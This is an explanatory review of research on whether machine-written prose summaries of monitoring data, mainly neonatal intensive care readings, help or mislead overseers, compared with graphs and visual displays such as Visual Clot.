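# Do machine-written prose summaries of monitoring data help or mislead the people who oversee?

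## What a monitoring summary is and how oversight decisions are judged

A monitoring summary is a short prose account of what a patient, a computer network or an AI agent did over some period. (An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing a software fault.) Hospitals, clinical trials and network operations centres keep far more records than anyone can read. The overseer is the person who must decide from these records, called monitoring data, whether to change a treatment, stop a trial, shut off a server or approve an agent's work. Overseers have mostly worked from graphs and tables. Software can now write prose summaries for them, but it is an open question whether overseers decide better with them.

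Hunter, Gatt and colleagues, in *Using Natural Language Generation Technology to Improve Information Flows*, describe intensive care wards that measure up to ten variables, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, every second, or almost a million readings per patient per day. Printed one to a line, with fifty lines to a page, these readings would fill about 17,000 pages. The paper also cites an earlier project, Cognate, in which junior staff, who give most of the immediate care, spent about 5% of their time looking at the displays.

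*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for successful monitoring. The relevant cues must be available to the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. The paper is about AI systems, but the conditions apply equally well to a hospital ward and are useful for comparing the forms that monitoring data can take.

### From raw records to prose

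A raw log or a file of readings contains every recorded cue, but the reader has to find the few lines that matter, which is hopeless without help at a million readings a day. A table cuts the volume by giving, say, one value per hour. The reader still has to know which rows to compare, and a dangerous four-minute drop in blood oxygen can be missing from the table if it falls between two rows.

Graphs keep the drop visible and show several channels at once, so an experienced nurse can see that two of them moved together. But the reader has to tell a real change from a loose sensor, and Hunter and colleagues point out that users of graphs must filter out a lot of irrelevant detail to find a few important facts.

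The writer of a prose summary has already filtered the data. The summary can put events in order, link an action to its result, and reach someone who has only a phone or cannot see a screen. But the reader gets only the cues the writer picked, with no sign of where the others were. An overseer's performance with a graph therefore depends mostly on whether they notice the cues, whereas the person or system that writes a prose summary does much of the noticing for them.

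An AI agent's trace, the step-by-step record of its actions, tool results and stated reasons, is already mostly text. Summarising it means condensing text, whereas summarising a patient's readings, such as heart rate, means turning numbers into words. Both require choosing which events to include.

### How software writes a summary

*An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems* (Reiter, 2007) gave the standard four-stage design for programs that use hand-written rules to turn numbers and events into prose. BT-45, which a team at the University of Aberdeen built to summarise about 45 minutes of data on a baby in neonatal intensive care, shows how these stages work.

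1. **Signal analysis.** The program searches the sensor channels for patterns such as spikes and trends, and for artefacts, meaning readings that come from the equipment and not the patient.
2. **Data abstraction.** Rules combine small events into larger ones and link causes to effects. They draw on an ontology, a structured dictionary of medical concepts.
3. **Document planning.** Each event gets an importance score. Medical experts fix some scores in advance (a surgical operation always goes in), and the program computes others, for instance from how long a pattern lasted. The top events go into an outline. This is content selection, the step that settles which events the text mentions and which it drops.
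4. **Wording.** The program turns the outline into sentences. Specialists call this microplanning and realisation.

Reiter, Gatt and colleagues give an example from a real record in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons*. Staff tried to insert a line into a baby's vein at 13:53, 13:58 and 14:08, and removed it after each attempt, the last time at 14:09. The abstraction stage grouped these six log entries into one event, a failed line insertion lasting from 13:53 to 14:09, and the wording stage produced the sentence "There were 3 failed attempts to insert a peripheral venous line at 13:53."

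That sentence is probably more useful to a nurse than the six entries, but its timing can mislead because the program prints the time at which the grouped event began. Reiter and colleagues note that if the third attempt had succeeded, the same rule would have dated the success to 13:53, fifteen minutes before it happened. They could find this fault because the time came from a rule they could inspect. Reading the rules also helps predict what the text will leave out. BT-45's rules gave suspected sensor artefacts a low importance, so its summaries can be expected to have little on faulty sensors.

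A language model has no such rules to inspect. It takes in the record and an instruction as text and produces a summary, selecting events through billions of numerical weights. People can use the instruction to ask for particular events, but nobody can check in advance which events the summary will include, as they could with a score in a table.

Researchers can study how a model selects information by comparing its summaries. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models summarize the same document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, to show which information they keep when space is short. Across 13 models, the choices were fairly stable, and repeated runs of one model agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. However, when the researchers asked the models directly how important each topic was, the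 answers did not match what the summaries had kept. The summaries also matched human experts' ratings only weakly.

The models dated from 2024 at the latest, and the documents were research papers and meeting transcripts, not monitoring data. Newer models may well choose what to include more as an expert would. Testing would still be the only way to learn what a given model tends to leave out, and asking the model is a poor substitute.

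### Omission, fabrication and framing

Here is an invented log from a hospital night shift.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:14 | Blood oxygen saturation falls from 97% to 84% |
| 02:15 | Nurse raises supplied oxygen from 30% to 45% |
| 02:19 | Saturation back to 95% |
| 02:40 | Saturation falls to 79% |
| 02:41 | Nurse raises supplied oxygen to 60% |
| 02:46 | Saturation back to 94% |
| 02:50 | Nurse sends a blood sample to the laboratory |

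An omission is something important in the record that the summary leaves out. "Saturation fell to 84% at 02:14 and recovered within five minutes" is true but leaves out the second, deeper fall, so a doctor who reads only that sentence has no reason to go and check on the patient.

A fabrication is a statement that the record does not support. "The blood sample taken at 02:50 was normal" would be one, since the log holds no result. EHRIntelligence reported a real case from a medical viewpoint article by Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan. A chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a cough, and the language model's summary added "fever", which could push a clinician towards diagnosing pneumonia. Hand-written rules can fabricate too, as in the line-insertion example, where the rule would have given the wrong time.

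Framing is a choice of words or emphasis that shifts the decision without changing the facts. For example, "Saturation recovered from both dips and is back to 94% on 60% oxygen" and "Saturation has dropped twice and only reaches 94% on 60% oxygen" give the same figures, but the first reads as if the patient can wait until morning and the second as if they can't. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* quotes a warning from Goodman and her co-authors that a summary's length, organisation and tone could all nudge clinicians.

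*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The range is so wide mostly because the rate depends on the model, the task and the definition of fabrication. Combining different types of error makes the rates even harder to interpret, so it helps when reviewers score each type separately, as they did for 100 emergency visits in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*.

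Framing is harder to count. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used a classifier to label source texts and their summaries as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases. The models were small or old, including GPT-3.5-turbo, the texts were product reviews and news interviews, and the researchers assumed, without testing it on readers, that a change of tone changes decisions. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied news summaries from 27 models and often found more framing than in human-written summaries. Their definition of framing includes selective omission, so their rates don't measure wording alone. The distinction between wording and omission matters because a reader may be able to allow for a rosy tone but can't allow for an omitted event they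 don't know about.

### Scoring the decision

The test of a summary is what the overseer does after reading it, since an accurate summary can still lead to bad decisions and a clumsy one can lead to good ones. An anomaly is an event in the record that should change the overseer's decision. Acting on an anomaly is a hit, and failing to act on one is a miss. Acting when there was no anomaly is a false alarm, and leaving a normal case alone is a correct rejection.

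This is the vocabulary of signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how willing they are to act. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI work. With H as the share of anomalies that the overseer acts on and F as the share of normal cases that set off a false alarm, the two measures are:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

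The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′, or sensitivity, means better discrimination, and a higher c, or criterion, means more reluctance to act. Both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are needed because a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", as the same work puts it. An overseer who always raises the alarm never misses anything.

Overall accuracy does not show this split. In an invented example, overseers use the record to judge 100 monitoring periods, 10 of which contain an anomaly, and then use prose summaries to judge a comparable set.

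| | From the record | From summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 10 anomalies) | 8 | 5 |
| Misses | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms (of 90 normal periods) | 18 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 91 |

With the summaries, accuracy rises from 80% to 91% even though misses more than double. There are nine normal periods for every anomaly, so the fall in false alarms outweighs the extra misses. Sensitivity is about 1.7 in both columns, so the summaries have not helped these overseers distinguish anomalies from normal periods. They have only made the overseers less willing to act, with c rising from 0 to about 0.85. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the summaries are clearly better. Once a miss is about five times as bad, the record is better, and on a ward or in a drug trial a miss could easily be worse than that.

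Other single scores have the same weakness. In the neonatal experiments with BT-45, each participant's score was the percentage of the appropriate actions they chose minus the percentage of the inappropriate ones. In a scenario with 4 appropriate and 12 inappropriate actions, a cautious doctor who chooses one appropriate action and nothing else gets 0.25, the same score as a doctor who chooses three appropriate actions and six inappropriate ones.

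The score should also include time, because the main reason to have a summary is to save it. A fair comparison either gives every reader the same amount of time or reports the time taken alongside the errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily indicate whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Confidence is more informative when reported with correctness, because an overseer who misses an anomaly and feels sure is unlikely to go back to the record.

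Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. How often people follow the machine overall is a bad measure of it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with three yes-or-no cases. The machine is right in two of them, and the person follows it in two. The person gets all three right if they reject the machine's one error, but only one right if they reject a correct answer instead. They follow the machine 66.7% of the time either way, but their accuracy is 100% in the first scenario and 33.3% in the second.

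Researchers have to score the cases where the machine is right separately from those where it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the usual scheme, in which people decide, see the machine's advice, and decide again. Switching from a right answer to follow wrong advice counts as overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice counts as underreliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with two AI helpers missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The rate of being misled rose above 10% when both helpers gave the same wrong answer.

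The scheme is hard to apply directly to summaries. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a first decision before they saw the advice. An overseer usually reads the summary first, and so has no first decision. A researcher can instead compare readers who receive, for the same period, an accurate summary, a summary with a planted omission or fabrication, or the record. Without the flawed summaries, the test can't detect overreliance. If 95% of a machine's summaries support the right decision, a reader who accepts all of them scores 95% without catching any errors.

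People who build and study monitoring systems disagree about what overseers should see. Some think prose helps because a good summary picks out what matters and puts it in order. Others would show overseers the data itself, since any summary discards evidence before they can judge it. Some worry that overseers will trust fluent prose more than its accuracy justifies. Still others accept prose only as a guide to the record, with each statement pointing to the entries behind it.

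## The view that prose summaries improve decisions

Most of the case for prose comes from researchers in Aberdeen and Edinburgh. Intensive care units had installed screens that plot each patient's readings as trend lines, but studies in the 1990s found that the screens did not necessarily improve care. James Hunter, a computer scientist at Aberdeen, and Robert Logie, an Edinburgh psychologist who studies working memory, were among those who thought the graphs might be part of the problem. With Anna Law, Ehud Reiter, Albert Gatt and others, they set out to learn whether doctors and nurses would make better decisions with a written description of the same readings.

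A 2016 survey of the field, *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems*, stated that text can support decisions better than graphs, even when the data is uncertain. It cited three experiments as evidence, two in neonatal intensive care and one with weather forecasts.

### Why prose might help

Trend lines from a neonatal ward are full of sensor artefacts. Experienced staff recognise them quickly, but junior staff often can't. Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues argue in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (2010) that junior staff therefore have to rely on working memory, the limited store in which people keep information while using it. A dense graph fills that store. If a summary leaves out the artefacts, the reader has less to hold in mind and more attention left for deciding what to do.

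In *Non-Experts Struggle with Information Graphics*, Reiter (2017) believes that junior doctors and engineers read clean graphs fairly well but struggle to tell signal from noise in messy ones, especially under pressure. Reiter adds that they tend to describe the lines without working out what is happening inside the patient or the machine. Reiter bases this on experience and knew of no study that had measured it.

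Prose can also state how events are connected. If a graph shows a dip in oxygen saturation near a marker for a new ventilator setting, the reader has to work out whether the setting caused the dip or was a response to it. A sentence can state which with one word. In *Text or Graphics?*, Reiter (2016) lists causes, the origin of data and doubts about its quality among the things that words may convey best, but considers graphs better for showing a location on a map. Hunter and colleagues hold that the structure of a text allows it to present all the relevant facts about a patient as one coherent picture.

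### Expert-written text against graphs

Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) ran the first test, in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*. They recruited forty neonatal intensive care staff, eight from each of five groups ranging from junior nurses to senior doctors. Participants viewed scenarios on a screen, each covering about 40 minutes of a baby's readings, and chose the actions they thought appropriate from a list of 18, including doing nothing. Half of the scenarios were presented as trend graphs and half as texts, which two experts had written to describe the baby's state without interpreting it.

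Staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text than when they viewed graphs, and they took about as long with either format. Yet most said they preferred the graphs. Reiter suggests that they may simply have been more comfortable with what they were used to. It would therefore be unwise to choose a display by asking overseers which one they like.

The 2005 score counted only appropriate actions, so participants could raise it by selecting many actions. The team that ran the second experiment later rescored the old data with a penalty for inappropriate actions, and text still scored significantly higher.

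That second experiment, by van der Meulen and colleagues, involved 35 staff of the neonatal unit at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, including all of its junior and senior doctors. Twelve of them had taken part in the first experiment. The researchers built 24 new scenarios from real records of about 45 minutes each. In 21 scenarios, the record led up to a moment when ward staff had acted, for instance by removing a breathing tube. In the other three, the baby had needed no intervention.

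Each participant saw eight scenarios as graphs, eight as expert text and eight as text from BT-45, the rule-based program from Aberdeen, with three minutes for each scenario. The formats rotated between participants, so every scenario appeared in all three. Nobody told the participants that a computer had written some of the texts, and none gave any sign of knowing.

To produce the expert texts, a consultant neonatologist and two experienced nurses each summarised every scenario and then agreed on a joint version. They left out artefacts, described only the obvious changes and avoided clinical interpretation. A computer scientist checked the drafts for any interpretation that remained.

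The same three clinicians decided which of the 18 actions were appropriate in each scenario, which were inappropriate because they could do harm, and which were merely unnecessary. In the paper's own example of the score, which subtracts the inappropriate share from the appropriate one, a scenario has two appropriate actions and 13 inappropriate ones. Someone who picks one of the two, along with two of the 13, scores

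$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{2}{13} \approx 0.35$$

The highest possible score is 1. These were the averages:

| | Graphs | Expert text | Computer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All staff | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

An overall test of the three formats gave p = 0.060, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If format made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about six times in a hundred. In direct comparisons, expert text did significantly better than graphs, which repeats the 2005 design, and significantly better than computer text. Computer text and graphs did not differ significantly. The researchers also ran the analysis with the 24 scenarios as the sample instead of the 35 people. The difference between formats was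 then clearer (p below 0.005), with expert text again ahead of the other two.

So the advantage of expert text over graphs appeared twice, with different scenarios, but it was small. In a scenario with four appropriate actions, each is worth 0.25, so a gap of 0.06 amounts to about one more right action in every four scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that the effects were small, but say they could not have recruited many more people with this expertise. They also argue, reasonably, that an effect found in a realistic simulation, with real records and working clinicians, is more likely to matter on a ward than one that appears only under tight laboratory control.

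The working-memory explanation has less support than the advantage of text. If text mainly helps people who can't yet spot artefacts, junior staff should gain the most from it. Junior nurses did, improving from 0.31 with graphs to 0.43 with expert text. But junior doctors gained no more than senior nurses, and the benefit of text did not differ significantly between groups in either experiment. The second experiment had eight or nine people per group, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

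### How much of the gain came from the prose

The clinicians who wrote the expert texts also wrote the answer key. Suppose they thought the important sign in a scenario was a slow fall in the temperature of a baby's foot. They would probably mention it in the text and also list "manage temperature" as an appropriate action. Readers of the text would then earn credit for adopting the clinicians' view, which readers of the graph would have to reach on their own. An answer key written by other clinicians would have avoided this problem.

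The score also favours people who tick more boxes. In the scenario with two appropriate and 13 inappropriate actions, picking one of each scores 0.42 and picking two of each scores 0.85, although half of the choices are appropriate in both cases. The researchers also checked what share of the actions that staff chose were appropriate, and found no significant difference between the three formats. Staff with expert text therefore chose more of the appropriate actions, but there is no good evidence that they were better at telling appropriate actions from inappropriate ones. Choosing more of the appropriate actions is still an improvement where a missed treatment is worse than an unnecessary one.

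A harder problem is that the experts both picked the changes worth mentioning and described them in prose, while the people with graphs got the raw lines, including artefacts. A graph that an expert had cleaned and annotated might have helped them as much as the prose did, but neither experiment included one.

The graphs in the 2010 study reflected some of the experts' selection, because the markers beneath them for events on the ward, such as treatments, covered only events that the expert texts mentioned. Expert text still did better. This also makes the computer text's tie with the graphs look slightly better, since BT-45 selected its events unaided.

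The most obvious objection to expert-written summaries is the time they take. Reiter and colleagues report that some of the texts in the 2005 experiment took several hours to write and covered only about 40 minutes of data. No ward could work that way, so the advantage of expert text is useful in practice only if a machine can reproduce it.

### Text written by a computer

BT-45 did not reproduce it. Hunter and colleagues called the result disappointing but were encouraged that computer text tied with graphs. The 2010 paper adds that the text format was unfamiliar to staff, who saw graphs at work every day. It also describes computer text as at least as good as graphs, which is too strong because an experiment with 35 people could miss a modest disadvantage as easily as a modest benefit.

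The researchers thought BT-45 fell short mainly because it could not tell a story. In one record, a baby on a ventilator deteriorated badly. The experts' text described the events in order. At 17:00 oxygen saturation was down to 20% and the heart rate was falling. At 17:02 staff removed the breathing tube, and by 17:08 they had put in a new one and saturation was back in the 80s. BT-45's text included "a number of successive desaturations down to 0" over 24 minutes and, a few sentences later, "The baby was resuscitated. The baby had bruised skin." A reader could not tell which event led to which, or whether the crisis was over.

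Another pair of texts comes closer to isolating the effect of wording, because they give nearly the same facts. The experts wrote that the baby "is warm centrally but T2 drifts down", where T2 is the toe temperature. BT-45 listed the two temperatures as separate readings and mentioned the fall in T2 a paragraph later, so only the experts' sentence draws attention to the contrast between a warm body and a cooling foot. BT-45 fell well behind the experts in the scenarios that called for managing temperature, though it matched them in most of the others.

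So better narrative would plausibly have closed some of the gap. But the expert texts also tended to be longer and often mentioned different events, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was due to narrative.

Hunter and colleagues also replied that the ban on interpretation was an artificial rule, which made the comparison with graphs fair but need not apply to a working system. They added that a ward could use both formats, with text beside the graphs to reinforce the important messages. But a summary that interprets the data is closer to advice, and it brings in the risk of overreliance that the ban largely kept out of the experiment.

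Computer-written text looked better when compared with a long written record. In *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (2013) gave 21 clinicians, nine of them final-year medical students, the histories of two cancer patients, one with a file of 43 documents and the other with a file of 11. Each clinician got the full file for one patient and three computer-written summaries for the other, and answered ten questions about each patient. They answered 80% of the questions correctly with the summaries and 75% with the files, a difference that was not significant, but the summaries cut their answering time by just over half.

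This is the best evidence here that a machine's summary can save time without measurably reducing accuracy. But the clinicians were answering factual questions, such as what surgery the patient had undergone and where the cancer had come back, and did not have to decide on any treatment. Clinical advisers had picked the questions as the key ones for a doctor meeting a new cancer patient, and the summaries covered just that kind of event. A question about something unusual, mentioned in only one letter out of 43, would have been a harder test.

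### Ratings from the ward

The Aberdeen group also tested a program on the ward. *BT-Nurse*, by Hunter, Freer and colleagues, describes a two-month trial in the Edinburgh unit of software that used live records to summarise a twelve-hour shift of a baby's care in under a minute. The summaries covered only breathing and circulation, two of the ten body systems in a full report. Nurses going off and coming on shift read and rated summaries about babies in their own care.

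The trial collected 165 ratings from 54 nurses. They agreed that the summary was understandable in 90.3% of ratings, accurate in 70.3% and helpful in 58.8%. Most of the other answers were neutral. Nurses disputed a summary's accuracy in 5.5% of ratings. Those who had just spent the shift with the baby did so more often than those arriving (9.6% against 2.2%), but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly overall.

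The nurses' comments were more critical. The researchers split them into 237 fragments, of which 109 concerned missing content. Some nurses asked for subjects that BT-Nurse was never meant to cover, such as nutrition, but even excluding those requests, far more asked for additional content than for less. One nurse wanted the summary to point out that the baby was very small and had a size 2.0 breathing tube. BT-Nurse never reported tube size because it usually doesn't matter.

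Another 46 fragments were about incorrect content, mostly due to software bugs. For example, the program sometimes listed problems as current after they had been resolved. But one nurse wrote that BT-Nurse had picked up a change in heart rate trend "that I had not noticed". Supporters of prose summaries hope for this kind of help, but this was a single comment.

*What is in a text and what does it do* (Sambaraju, Reiter and colleagues, 2011) also reports a lack of narrative. It quotes a nurse who found BT-Nurse's statements accurate but said they "do not present a 'picture' of current condition". The researchers compared BT-Nurse's output with summaries that an expert nurse had written from the same records. BT-Nurse gave more clock times and trends but fewer links between events, and it never described anything as lasting over a period, so it could not present one event as happening during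 another. In one pair of texts that the researchers examined closely, with the computer text taken from an early version of the program, the nurse opened with the baby's condition on admission, while BT-Nurse opened with a fall in oxygen saturation and did not mention the baby until several lines later.

This trial collected nurses' ratings but did not measure whether the nurses planned care any better. Hunter, Freer and colleagues say that a clinical trial would have to measure what happened to patients instead of what nurses thought. In the 2005 experiment, most staff preferred the format with which they did worse, which is a reason for caution about relying on ratings.

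Later writers have sometimes overlooked this distinction. In *Natural Language Processing in Nursing Practice for Clinical Reasoning and Workflow*, Iwase, Teshima and colleagues (2026) write that BT-Nurse reduced the loss of information at handover, which the trial did not measure. They screened 2,889 records for evaluations of language software in real nursing work and found only six. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they describe direct evidence about nurses' decisions as limited.

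### The weather game

Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, tested prose descriptions of uncertain data on the general public. Many people have trouble understanding risk when it is given in numbers. In one study they cite, about 30% of German and American participants could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the biggest risk.

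They recruited 442 players through social media for an online game. Each player read forecasts of rain and temperature for two places, chose where to send an ice-cream vendor, and said how confident they were. The game then drew the weather at random using the forecast probabilities. It paid or charged the player based on both the choice and the confidence, so that high confidence was rewarded only when it was justified.

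Some players saw graphs, some saw text and some saw both. Two rule-based programs wrote the text. One followed guidelines from the World Meteorological Organization, which assign a fixed phrase to each range of probabilities. The other imitated the way BBC presenters talk.

| | Average gain, all players | Average confidence, all players | Average gain, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 81 | 78.5% | 61 |
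| Text | 101 | 66.0% | 114 |
| Both | 118 | 83.7% | 118 |

Players with text alone earned about 25% more than those with graphs alone, but the paper gives no significance test for that comparison among all players. Players with both earned significantly more than those with graphs alone (p = 0.03), but not significantly more than those with text alone.

Women's gains nearly doubled with text, from 61 to 114, while men earned about the same with every format. Gkatzia and her co-authors conclude that the overall improvement was largely due to women, and that systems should adapt the format to the user. One subgroup result from an online game is not enough evidence to base a display for overseers on. But a similar difference could have gone unnoticed in the 2010 neonatal experiment, because 24 of its 35 staff were women and its analysis did not separate their scores from the men's.

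Players who saw only text were the least confident, even though they earned more than players with graphs. An overseer who decides well but feels unsure may waste time on extra checks. But compared with the text-only players, those with graphs were more confident than their results justified.

The wording of the forecasts matters more for monitoring than the averages do. For sunny intervals with a 30% chance of rain, the program based on the official guidelines described rain as "possible - less likely than not". The program that imitated presenters wrote "Mainly dry with sunny spells", which omits the chance of rain. Players did about equally well with the two styles.

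That is understandable in a game about ice cream, where the likelier outcome usually points to the right choice. Overseers often have to act on the less likely outcome. Suppose that missing an anomaly is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Acting is then the better choice whenever the probability of an anomaly is above

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for checking is one in six, or about 17%. A 30% chance that a baby's breathing tube has slipped is well above that, yet a summary in the "mainly dry" style would give the nurse no reason to check. People did well with simplified forecasts in the game, but the stakes there were fairly even, so the result doesn't establish that the same simplification is safe on a ward.

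### Text together with graphs

Supporters of prose do not now argue that it should replace graphs. Reiter (2024), in *Natural Language Generation*, reviews all three experiments and concludes that a combination of the two is usually best. In the 2010 experiment, computer-written text led to better decisions in some scenarios and graphs did in others. People also differ in how easily they take in words and pictures, so an overseer who has both is more likely to have one that suits them. Reiter would use graphs for the raw numbers, which are awkward in prose, and text for causes and background.

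This is sensible advice, but the neonatal experiments did not test it, because their participants never had text and graphs of the readings together. Van der Meulen and colleagues wrote that the value of combining them needed further investigation. In the weather game, the combination was not significantly better than text alone. Reiter also acknowledges that different graphs or texts might have changed the results.

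### From hand-written rules to language models

All the computer text in these experiments came from hand-written rules, so the results are a limited guide to how current software would perform. BT-45's most obvious fault was disjointed prose, and a current language model can turn the same events into a smooth account. That might be enough to match the experts if their texts were better because of their narrative, but smoother prose would not close the gap if the experts' advantage was knowing which events to mention.

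In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), health professionals working on cardiac risk used language-model summaries alongside charts of patients' data, including readings from wearable devices. Many read the summary first and then checked particular graphs. One said the summary spared them "making a summary in my head", which is close to what the Edinburgh psychologists had argued about working memory. These were the participants' impressions, and the study did not evaluate clinical performance.

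In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues had emergency physicians compare one-sentence summaries of 99 visits, written by a model and by physicians, without knowing which was which. The physicians rated the summaries for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) did examine decisions, and reports that clinicians' treatment choices changed when they worked from language-model summaries.

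*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) uses the data closest to what the neonatal staff had to read. It counts how many abnormal readings each summary mentioned, and how many abnormal stretches of more than 30 minutes. It also scores the summaries on standard automatic measures of text quality. The method that captured clinical events best, which gave the model plots of the data, scored lower on the standard measures. A developer who chose a summariser by those measures could therefore choose one that mentions fewer of the events an overseer needs to know about.

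## The view that overseers should see the data itself

The most direct way to keep a summariser from dropping an event is to show the overseer the data instead. Researchers who design hospital monitors usually do this. They agree with the Aberdeen group that columns of numbers and tangled trend lines are hard to read, but they want to replace them with better pictures of the readings rather than written descriptions.

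### The case for showing the readings

Anaesthetists tend to check their monitors in glances of one or two seconds. Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues (2020), in *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, argue that numbers are hard to take in that quickly. People can read only with the small, sharp centre of their vision, so they have to read numbers one at a time and then piece them together. They also have to identify each number, since a 94 could be a pulse, a blood pressure or an oxygen saturation. In contrast, people can take in several colours, shapes and movements at once, some of them from the corner of the eye. Prose has the same drawback as numbers, because people have to read it in order.

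A trend line also includes readings that no rule or language model would have ranked as important, and overseers can search it. Alberdi, Gilhooly and colleagues (2000), in *Computerisation and decision making in neonatal intensive care*, interviewed 34 doctors and nurses at the Simpson Maternity Hospital in Edinburgh, where bedside computers plotted each baby's readings. Of those interviewed, 91% said they looked back at earlier readings, and 88% said they would change the time scale. Someone with only a prose summary can't do either, and has to trust the writer about the order of events. A doctor with the graph can see whether the heart rate fell before or after the oxygen did, and can reject a colleague's explanation if it doesn't fit.

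There is a fair amount of evidence that better displays help. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 16 studies that compared a new type of patient monitor with a traditional one. In 12 of the studies, clinicians detected or responded to changes faster with the new monitor, and in 10 they were more accurate or treated patients more efficiently. The reviewers caution that weak methods undermine some of these results.

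### The review of intensive care displays

*Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance* (Lin, Trbovich and colleagues, 2019) is a systematic review and meta-analysis of displays that combine data from several sources. It covers 16 experiments with 410 clinicians and four surveys with 1,511 respondents. With the new displays, clinicians made more accurate decisions in eight of the 11 studies that measured accuracy and worked faster in eight of the 14 that measured time. But only 10% of the studies evaluated a display in a clinical setting, and the reviewers suspect that studies with disappointing results often went unpublished.

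The pooled figures in the meta-analysis are clinicians' questionnaire ratings of their own workload, not measures of their decisions. The median rating for mental demand, out of a maximum of 22, was 17 with paper records, 10 with ordinary electronic displays, and 8 each with tables and newer visualisations. The ratings for paper records came from a separate study of 26 people, so much of the gap could be due to different people doing different work. The electronic formats differed little, and Lin and her co-authors concluded that no type of display was superior.

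They also state that computerised prose summaries did not improve decisions compared with graphs over time. This statement rests on the two neonatal experiments described in the previous section, which do not count heavily against prose. Law and colleagues tested only expert-written text, which beat graphs, and van der Meulen and colleagues found that computer-written text did about as well as graphs.

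The review's table of results gives a different impression from that statement. It lists both experiments as negative for accuracy and Law's as positive for staff preference. Staff did better with expert text but liked graphs more, so these ratings make sense only if the reviewers treated the graphs as the new display and the text as the comparator. This means that in two of the three studies where a display made decisions less accurate, the display was a set of graphs and the comparator was prose.

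### Pictures that interpret the data

The largest gain in these studies came from Visual Clot, an animated picture of a blood clot. When a patient bleeds heavily during surgery, anaesthetists can run a test called ROTEM, which plots how a blood sample clots as several curves. To tell whether heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, is still active, they have to check whether clotting starts late on one curve but at the normal time on another, which tests for the effect of heparin. Visual Clot makes this comparison for them and adds a heparin symbol to the picture. It also draws any missing component of the clot in dashed lines.

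In *Improving decision making through presentation of viscoelastic tests*, Rössler, Meybohm and colleagues (2020) asked 60 physicians to choose treatments from ROTEM results, shown either as the standard curves or as an animated blood clot called Visual Clot. The median share of correct decisions was 100% with Visual Clot and 44% with the standard display, and physicians decided about 19 seconds faster with Visual Clot. Experience with ROTEM helped them read the curves but made no difference with Visual Clot. In *Effects of an Animated Blood Clot Technology (Visual Clot)*, medical students and inexperienced doctors also did far better with Visual Clot.

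Visual Clot's developers ran these studies, and they found a smaller gain under more realistic conditions. Castellucci, Malorgio and colleagues (2023), in *Coagulation Management of Critically Bleeding Patients With Viscoelastic Testing*, analysed 59 simulated 15-minute emergencies with a patient simulator, real drugs and an actor as the surgeon. They randomly assigned anaesthesia teams to use either Visual Clot or the curves. Teams with Visual Clot completed the treatments indicated by the test at 1.56 times the rate of the other teams (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.47). They gave the first correct product after a median of 269 seconds, against 370 seconds for teams with the curves. But their overall management of clotting, which included steps such as warming the patient, was not clearly better, and their workload was the same.

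Visual Clot is also a poor example of showing overseers the data itself. The software uses cut-off values to mark each component of the clot as present or absent, so a doctor can't see that a result was borderline. The researchers used scenarios with clear-cut disorders and acknowledge that results from real patients may be harder to interpret. A sentence such as "heparin is still active, fibrin and platelets are normal" would give the same interpretation, and physicians might do just as well with it, but these studies did not test one. It is also unfair to compare Visual Clot's large gain with the small gain from expert text in the neonatal experiments, because the writers of that text had to avoid interpreting the readings.

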